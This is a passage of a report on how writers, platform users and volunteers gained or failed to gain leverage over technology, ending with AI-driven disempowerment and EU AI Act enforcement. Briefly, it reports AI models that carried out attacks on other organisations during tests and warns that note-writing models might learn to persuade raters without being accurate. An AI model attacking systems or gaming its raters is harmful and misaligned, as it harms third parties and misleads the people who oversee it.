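The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a union of about 11,500 film and television writers, negotiates a single contract with all the major studios. When its leaders began planning the 2023 talks, AI was not on their list of demands. According to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024), AI became a priority within months because members had tried ChatGPT and feared that a better version could replace them.

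On 1 May the WGA (2023) published its demands alongside the studios' replies. It wanted to ban AI from writing or rewriting scripts, the use of AI text as source material, and the training of AI on scripts covered by the contract. The studios rejected the whole proposal and offered an annual meeting to discuss technology. Federal labour law allowed them to refuse to bargain over AI at all, because it treats the choice of technology as a management decision.

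The guild therefore called a strike, which did not depend on the studios' willingness to talk. The WGA (2023) told members they now had to exert "the maximum leverage possible" by withholding their labour, and they stopped work on 2 May. Film and television actors began their own strike in July, which halted more productions. By August, after 113 days, the studios had conceded a little. Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* reports that they promised writers would not be "disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script. The guild rejected this offer, and the strike ended after 148 days with much more detailed terms.

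| Demand in May 2023 | Contract of 2023 | Contract of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not write or rewrite scripts | Studios may give writers AI drafts, but must disclose them and treat the human as the first writer | Unchanged |
| AI text may not count as source material | Won | Unchanged |
| Nobody may train AI on writers' scripts | Not won; both sides reserve their legal rights | Studios must tell the guild about some licences and discuss them on request |

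The rule about source material protects writers' pay. Brookings puts the minimum fee for an original screenplay at just over $160,000 for a high-budget film, and the fee for a rewrite at just over a quarter of that. Without the rule, a studio could have produced a draft with AI, hired a writer to "rewrite" it and saved more than $100,000. In an example in the WGA (2023) contract text, a company that gives a writer an AI screenplay to rewrite must pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus an extra sum due when a writer starts without assigned material. The AI draft also can't reduce the writer's screen credit.

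Studios cannot force writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to write scripts. They can still refuse to let a writer use AI, and can require writers to use programs that do not produce text, such as plagiarism detectors. The studios also agreed to meet with the guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use AI.

The sequence of offers is good evidence of leverage. The members' wishes changed in early 2023, and the guild changed its demands to match. The studios went from offering a meeting to accepting enforceable terms, even though the law still let them refuse to bargain over AI. This was responsive representation in Pettit's sense, and members had the last word because they voted on the agreement, which 99% approved, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

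Apart from the strike, the studios had their own reason to keep writers involved, because the US Copyright Office protects only works by human authors. That could explain why they accepted human credit, but not why they agreed to pay a full screenplay fee for revising a machine's draft. Public support also helped the writers. In an August 2023 Gallup poll, 72% of Americans sided with them and 19% with the studios.

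In 2026 the two sides reached a deal within weeks (Fortune, 2026), without a strike. The WGA (2026) says the new contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023, but the guild's main aim was to rescue the writers' health fund. The studios agreed to contribute an extra $280 million, and the guild accepted higher premiums and stricter eligibility rules for its members.

The new AI clause is narrow. It requires a studio to give notice when it is paid to let an unaffiliated company train a publicly available commercial system on writers' scripts (WGA, 2026). The guild may then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any". A studio that trains a private model on its own scripts does not have to give notice, although the guild can raise the subject at the twice-yearly meetings. Of the rights Mushkani lists, the clause gives writers consultation but not a veto. The guild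 has also pursued the question by endorsing legislation and filing briefs in copyright cases, including one in November 2025 (WGA, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The two sides may have settled quickly because the studios feared another strike, or because the guild was too weak to threaten one while the industry was shrinking. Members were a little less united than before, voting 4,282 to 456 for the contract (WGA, 2026). The contract runs for four years instead of the usual three, until May 2030. Writers can rely on its terms until then, but they will also wait longer to bargain for better ones while AI models continue to improve.

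### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook users noticed that the company had changed its terms and appeared to claim rights over their posts even after they closed their accounts. Tens of thousands joined a protest group, and a privacy organisation prepared a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. Facebook restored the old terms within days. It then promised to put future changes to a user vote if more than 7,000 people commented on them, and to treat the result as binding if more than 30% of active users took part.

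| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | Votes needed | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, on new terms | About 666,000 | 0.3% | 74% in favour | About 60 million | Adopted them |
| June 2012, on changes to its terms and data policy | About 343,000 | 0.04% | 87% against | About 270 million | Adopted them |
| December 2012, on ending the votes, among other changes | About 669,000 | 0.07% | 88% against | About 300 million | Ended the votes |

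In June 2012, a user vote would have bound Facebook only if turnout had been almost 800 times higher. Even if all 343,000 voters had switched sides, the company would still have been free to do as it liked. The right to vote therefore failed the counterfactual test, because no realistic change in users' preferences or turnout would have changed the outcome. In December, a binding result required about as many votes as there were people in the United States, all within a week.

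The threshold also gave supporters of a change a reason not to vote. Suppose 20% of users opposed a new policy and 15% supported it. If both groups voted, turnout would be 35% and the policy would fail. If the supporters abstained, turnout would be 20%, below the threshold, and Facebook could go ahead.

Facebook had a reasonable case for some threshold, since without one a few hundred thousand people could have made rules for a billion. But it could have solved this problem in other ways, such as by letting a few thousand randomly chosen users make a binding decision. When it proposed to end the votes, it said that the system rewarded the number of comments over their quality. Facebook also controlled the options. Users could choose between the current documents and its own drafts, but they could not propose a third version.

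Facebook users had more influence without a vote in February 2009 than with one in 2012. The 2009 protest threatened the company with bad publicity and a regulator's attention, and Facebook could not dismiss those threats by citing a turnout figure. Nothing outside the company protected the vote, so Facebook could abolish it under the voting rules themselves.

### Community Notes on X

Every day, users of the social network X volunteer to write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and their ratings determine whether the public sees it. The programme, Community Notes, began in 2021 as Birdwatch.

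A simple majority would let whichever political camp had more volunteers decide everything. X instead looks for notes that people rate as helpful even though they usually disagree. The basic version of its software predicts each rating with this equation:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous a volunteer tends to be, and f_u is the volunteer's position on a scale of viewpoints. The note has a slant, f_n, and a helpfulness score, i_n, which measures the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain. The software estimates all the positions from past ratings, and X does not ask for anyone's politics, so two volunteers count as different if they have tended to disagree about notes. A note generally needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to appear.

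Suppose there are two camps, at +1 and −1 on the scale, and μ and i_u add up to 0.4 for everyone. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. If the first camp gives a note 1 and the second gives it 0, the equation fits with a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of only 0.1. The score stays at 0.1 even if the first camp supplies 90 of every 100 ratings. If 80% of each camp finds a note helpful, its slant is 0 and its score is 0.4, which is just enough. (The real software also shrinks its estimates towards zero, which makes the test harder to pass.)

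Each camp can therefore block a note but cannot publish one alone, which gives each a voting power of 1/2 if both vote as blocs. The rule protects the smaller camp, but it also keeps many notes off the site. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of notes had never appeared publicly. The rule works worst on the questions that divide people most, as did the rule Anthropic used to select the public's principles.

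Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that a published note cut a post's later reposts by nearly half. The reduction in total reposts is much smaller, because notes often appear after most of the reposting has happened. The volunteers also have no say over whether X removes a post, recommends it to more people or suspends its author.

In July 2025 X began a pilot in which AI models could write notes. Human volunteers still rated the notes, and those written by AI had to pass the same test as any other. Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked at X, defended this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argued that models can cover far more posts than volunteers, and can learn from the ratings which notes people with different views find helpful. But they warned that models might learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate,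 that raters might face more notes than they could check, and that human writers might lose interest.

When AI writes notes, volunteer raters keep their power to approve or block them, and may gain some influence over the models that learn from their ratings. But the people who run the models increasingly decide which notes there are to rate, which is a form of agenda control. A threat by human writers to stop contributing would also put less pressure on X if software could replace them.

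X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can recalculate which notes should appear. This makes it harder for the company to suppress a single note in secret, but it doesn't stop X from changing the rule openly. In February 2025 Elon Musk, X's owner, said that governments and the traditional media were gaming the system and that he was working to fix it. Volunteers decide individual cases, as Meta's Oversight Board does, but they had no vote on whether he should change the system, and no independent trust or contract protects their role.

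### Exit, voice and countervailing power

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Voice usually works better when the organisation believes people might leave, but it weakens if the most demanding members leave first and nobody remains to complain.

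A strike combines the two. The writers withdrew their work together, intending to return, and used the cost of their absence to make the studios listen. A Facebook user could also leave, but would lose touch with friends there, and the company would hardly notice one closed account. On X, a note needs approval from people who usually disagree, so if one camp left, the volunteers who stayed might even find it harder to get any note published.

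Kidney patients could not leave, since there was no other legal supply of organs. Donor families could in principle refuse consent, which gave the network a reason to keep their trust, but there is no sign that they threatened to. The patients relied on voice, which had some force because federal law supported it. Hirschman's scheme therefore needs to include groups that have no exit but still have leverage because someone else can compel the decision-maker.

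Archon Fung and Erik Olin Wright used a broader term, countervailing power, in a 2003 essay on participatory government. They meant any mechanism that reduces or cancels the advantages of those who usually dominate a decision. They argued that even with good procedures, a forum where officials and residents solve problems together tends to serve whoever was already strong unless the weaker side has power of its own.

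| Group | Countervailing power | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | Board seats, public comment and anti-discrimination law | The federal government |
| Writers | A collective refusal to work, then an enforceable contract | Nobody before the contract expires |
| Facebook users | Protest and publicity; the vote added almost nothing | Facebook could end the vote, but not the protests |
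| Community Notes volunteers | Unpaid work that X needs | X, by finding substitutes or changing the rule |

The Community Notes rule gives each camp of volunteers power over the other, but gives neither camp power over X, the company that runs it. A company could run a perfectly balanced process like this among its users and still make every important decision itself.

Fung and Wright also warned that the skills of confrontation differ from those of cooperation. A union that can stop a film may lack the skills to design a formula for allocating kidneys. The writers' contract is an attempt to combine the two approaches. The guild can cooperate at the twice-yearly meetings on AI and return to confrontation when the contract ends.

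### How typical the cases are

These four cases cannot show how often such efforts succeed. All of them left plenty of records, and two became well known largely because the affected people won something. Fortune (2023) reported that many experts saw the writers' deal as a forerunner of labour battles to come, which is one reason so many people studied it. Efforts that fail early are rarely written about, such as when a tenants' group asks to see a city's software, receives no reply and gives up.

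The resulting error can be large. Suppose 1,000 groups seek a binding say and 50 get one. If researchers write up half of the successes but only one failure in 20, the published record will contain 25 successes and about 48 failures. A reader would conclude that roughly a third of such efforts succeed, when only 5% do.

The winners may also have had advantages that other groups lack. Brookings points out that few employers share the studios' interest in copyright, that most workers AI is likely to affect have no union, and that the writers were indispensable only "for now". To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to start from a list made before anyone knew the results, such as all union contract negotiations in a given year where workers raised AI. They could compare what the workers asked for with what they got, and check whether those who could halt production did better than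 those who could only object.

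## Whether control over a model amounts to control over society's direction

Suppose the public won a binding vote on the rules of the AI model that most people in the country use, which is far more than the screenwriters or the kidney patients won. The company writes the vote into its charter, courts can enforce it, and no executive can veto the result. This arrangement would be at L3 or above on the Democracy Levels. The voters would control the model's outputs, but many other people's decisions would still affect whether they had work and what laws they lived under.

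### What the vote would govern

Voters could decide how the model discusses politics or when it refuses a request. Those rules would affect outcomes beyond the model's own behavior only where someone relies on the model.

| Decision | A rule that voters might pass | What others would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | The model must mention job losses when it advises on a new factory | Directors and lenders decide whether to build the factory |
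| Hiring | The model must not rank applicants by age | Employers decide how many people to hire |
| Where to use the model | The model must refuse to choose military targets | The army can buy a different model |
| Law | The model must list objections to any bill it drafts | The legislature decides whether to pass the bill |

The gap between controlling a model and controlling society's direction would narrow if models did more of the work. When an employer only asks the model for advice, the rule about age changes one of the things the employer reads, but it affects who gets a job once the model chooses whom to interview. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) predicts that agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions towards a goal, are likely to become the main way people use digital technology. Whoever set the agents' rules would then govern a large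 part of daily life. But employers would still choose which tasks to hand over, and an employer who disliked the voters' rules could switch to a competitor's model unless a law covered every model on the market.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that even such a law would be enough. It argues that firms and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people exert explicit control by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Firms and governments also have an implicit incentive, because firms need workers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and both suffer if they neglect the people they depend on. For example, a government that wants a productive economy has a reason to build schools even if no voter asks for them.

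Kulveit and colleagues suspect that a state's dependence on its citizens does more than elections to keep it serving them. They suggest that people overlook this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it. Much of citizens' leverage comes from being able to withhold what the state needs.

AI could remove the dependence by doing most work better and more cheaply, including managing and deciding. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and a state that keeps them in charge may fall behind other states. As the need for people shrinks, the explicit means of control weaken too. A strike costs an employer nothing if it doesn't need the workers, and consumers without wages have little money to move from one company to another. People might still live well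 on dividends or state payments while having hardly any influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer secure even basic necessities.

The change could reach the state through taxes. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from households and 20% from AI companies. It would lose 40% of its revenue if a tax revolt halved what households paid, but only 10% if the companies moved half their business abroad. If automation then left households paying 10% and the companies 90%, the same revolt would cost the government 5% of its revenue and the same departure 45%. Every citizen would still have one vote, but ministers would have far more reason to please the companies.

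Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its income from sources such as oil and depends little on taxing its citizens. Its rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and people who pay no tax participate less in politics.

Political scientists disagree about how well the oil states support this account. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that reliance on oil had not made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had hindered moves to democracy since the 1970s, when governments began to keep profits that foreign companies had taken before. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a new source of income, but Norway still needs its citizens to work, so its example does not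 show whether such institutions would survive in a state that didn't.

### Who would enforce the vote

Suppose the voters pass a rule that the company's model may not do the work of anyone a firm has dismissed in the past year. The company would lose sales, so it announces that it will ignore the rule. In a heavily automated economy, attempts to make it obey might go as follows.

1. The company's staff go on strike, as the screenwriters did. Its own models write the code and run the data centres, so it carries on without them.
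2. Its customers threaten to leave. But people without wages buy little, and most sales are now to other firms, which dislike the rule too.
3. The voters go to court and win. The judge then needs a government that is willing to enforce the ruling.
4. The government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, so enforcing the rule would cut its own income. Its ministries also rely on the company's model to draft laws and run services.
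5. The voters elect another government, which inherits the same budget. The old one might also refuse to leave, and it would have less to fear if machines had replaced the soldiers and police officers who could disobey it.

A government might enforce the rule anyway, because ministers believe in the constitution or rival politicians hold one another to it. But the public would then depend on their goodwill, like the subjects of the ruler who polls them every month. A technical safeguard, such as a release key held by a public panel, would last only as long as someone stopped the company or the state from seizing the key.

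Most of this sequence is forecast. The table separates what Kulveit and colleagues report about the present from what they think could happen.

| Subject | Observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century | The share falls towards zero |
| Spending | American consumers account for about 70% of GDP | Economic activity serves AI operations more than people |
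| Tax | Most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens | Taxes on AI profits take over |
| Security | Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders | Automated forces predict unrest and stop it early |
| Law | AI systems help to draft contracts and analyse legal documents | AI systems write and interpret much of the law |

The figures for work and spending predate 2025, but they show an economy that still depended heavily on people. They might not give much warning of a change. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers might therefore see little reason to object while they still had the power to do so.

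### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as driving events and society as passive. He argues that their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce negative feedback, meaning reactions that slow or reverse a process.

Expectations are one source of such reactions. Customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their savings and so cause it to fail. A forecast that AI will make people powerless can have the opposite effect, because those who believe it may organise in time to prevent that outcome. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when anticipation of advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development or use. He sees early signs in union bargaining over AI, hunger strikes, and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting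 their training data. He also expects some people to oppose this resistance. Those whose income depends on AI companies might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by people who had lost work or autonomy.

Jedlička also doubts that the same process would unfold everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets, China's ruling party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He therefore expects results to vary by place, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent disempowerment.

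The charge about feedback is a little too strong. The 2025 paper discusses regulation, redistribution and new democratic procedures, and it holds that people can still intervene. It argues that a remedy in one area can move the problem to another. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays every household an income, people depend on the state instead of employers for their living, while the state depends less on them. The paper's answer to the point about different countries is competition, because a state that gives up some of AI's benefits to protect its citizens' influence may lose ground to one that does not.

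Jedlička argues persuasively that conflict is likely, but conflict does not guarantee influence. He cites the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Resistance is much more likely to succeed if it begins while firms and armies still need people. Both accounts can be right if Kulveit and colleagues describe what happens when nobody reacts early enough and Jedlička explains why somebody probably will. He does not estimate how probable such a reaction is, and he accepts that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt.

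Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Most of them no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet governments hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. Evidently, people can influence governments by voting even when they don't work. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, who have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves, so pensioners' influence does not show what would happen if hardly anyone's work mattered.

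### Control through elected governments

A vote over one company's model is an odd place to start influencing investment, employment and law. Elected governments can already tax, spend and legislate on all three, and every adult citizen can vote without a company's invitation. Ovadya and colleagues call this objection to company panels the "government-only critique", which is also based on corporations' poor record of dealing with the wider harms of their activities.

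They reply that government action is crucial but insufficient. Companies know more about their systems and can decide faster than legislators. AI also crosses borders, and some governments are undemocratic or have leaders who want to entrench their own power. Companies could develop and refine new democratic procedures before governments adopt them.

These are good reasons to have public processes inside companies as well as regulation, but not to replace regulation with them, since a panel at one company cannot bind its competitors or set taxes. A company's greater knowledge is also a reason to make it disclose what it knows, and the power to compel disclosure normally comes from the state.

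Lazar and Cuéllar argue that elections are not enough for self-government either, because the elected state must also have real influence over how people live. Even in a fair election, voters decide little if their government must follow the wishes of international banks on every budget. AI companies could gain similar power over governments. Lazar and Cuéllar put annual American wages and salaries at over $12.5 trillion, and the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta at about $2 trillion. The five companies would therefore double their revenue if they captured about a sixth of the American wage bill. This shift would require agents that can do a wide range of tasks as well as competent or expert people, and Lazar and Cuéllar present it as a danger without predicting the overall effect.

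In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Masley worries about what a majority would do with power over models. He contrasts pluralist democracy, in which people with very different beliefs share power without imposing one way of life, with "homogenizing" democracy, in which the majority's values govern everything. If a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim votes on every new building, its Muslims may never get a mosque. Masley objects to chatbots that mirror majority opinion for the same reason. He expects such chatbots would become more conservative and repeat popular errors, and he would prefer communities with different values to have their own models.

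His objection is to majority rule, so it has less force against a vote like Anthropic's 2023 exercise, in which a principle needed support from both opinion groups. Separate models would also protect minorities from one another's chatbots, but wouldn't give any of them more say over investment or law. Masley leaves those decisions to voters and their representatives. He wants democratic oversight of AI's larger risks, and concedes that AI could erode the economic interdependence that gives powerful people a reason to respect ordinary voters. He also accepts that the beliefs of people whose views he rejects, such as the Taliban, would become relevant to a model's design if AI came to determine basically everything that happens, a future close to the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

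### What the European Union can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

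The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

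The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks their models had carried out on other organisations during tests. According to *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, it plans formal investigations of both companies, though perhaps not before January. A Commission spokesman told Bloomberg only that it had requested information and was studying the replies. The AI Act makes exceptions for research, so a case might depend on whether the companies had properly assessed the risks of their internal work. The attacks came to light in July, and a wait of about half a year before a formal investigation supports Ovadya and colleagues' point that governments are slow.

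A fine may not deter a large company. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If it sees a one-in-four chance of paying that, the expected cost is €300 million, and an early release that would earn €500 million still looks profitable. A recall is a stronger threat because it ends European sales. But it would also hurt every firm and ministry that used the model, so the threat would lose credibility if Europe came to depend on a few models for most of its work. This applies the argument of Kulveit and colleagues to a regulator, and it too is a forecast.

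European voters have some indirect control over the Commission, which uses these powers. They elect the European Parliament and their national governments, which together choose the Commission, and the Parliament can dismiss it by a two-thirds vote. No comparable public vote can remove an AI company's board. Organised groups can also advise the Commission through the AI Act Advisory Forum. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum's members elected two co-chairs in November, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views.

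Another part of the Act gives individuals a more direct remedy. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can complain to the authorities or go to court, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban governs a kind of output directly and applies to every supplier in the European market, which no company's panel could achieve. Victims do not have to persuade the developer that the rule is good.

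Even so, the AI Act covers only part of what the imagined voters wanted to influence. It can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it does not limit how many jobs a firm may automate or determine who receives the profits. European countries set most tax and redistribution policy in their own parliaments, where a majority would have to pass separate laws.

### What plural outputs could still do

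A legislature that wanted to pass such laws would need to know what different groups thought of them. If a bill proposed taxing AI profits and paying the money to households, an Overton-pluralistic answer could explain to a voter why some workers would prefer job protection, others would welcome the payments, and still others fear depending on the state. A model with accurate distributional pluralism could estimate for legislators how many tenants, homeowners and shopkeepers held each view. Legislators might then find a version that more groups could support, or at least know which groups' views they were voting against.

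Ovadya and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a group can endorse, does not produce formal policy that a government could implement directly. Somebody would still have to write the bill, and a group that agrees every household should benefit from AI might then disagree about the tax rate and who should pay it. The machine also works with the opinions that participants already hold and is not designed to inform them.

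Kulveit and colleagues go further and suggest developing AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep pace with automated institutions. A delegate could read every draft of the tax bill on a tenant's behalf and object within seconds. It would save her time and might spot a clause she would have missed. But if she no longer mattered to the government as a taxpayer, worker or voter, the government could ignore her delegate as easily as it could ignore her.

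Accurate information about a group can also help people who intend to disregard what the group wants. A model that showed what tenants wanted, how strongly they felt and which groups might join them would help a legislator write a better bill. It would also help a minister who opposed the bill predict when protests would begin and work out how little she could concede to prevent them.
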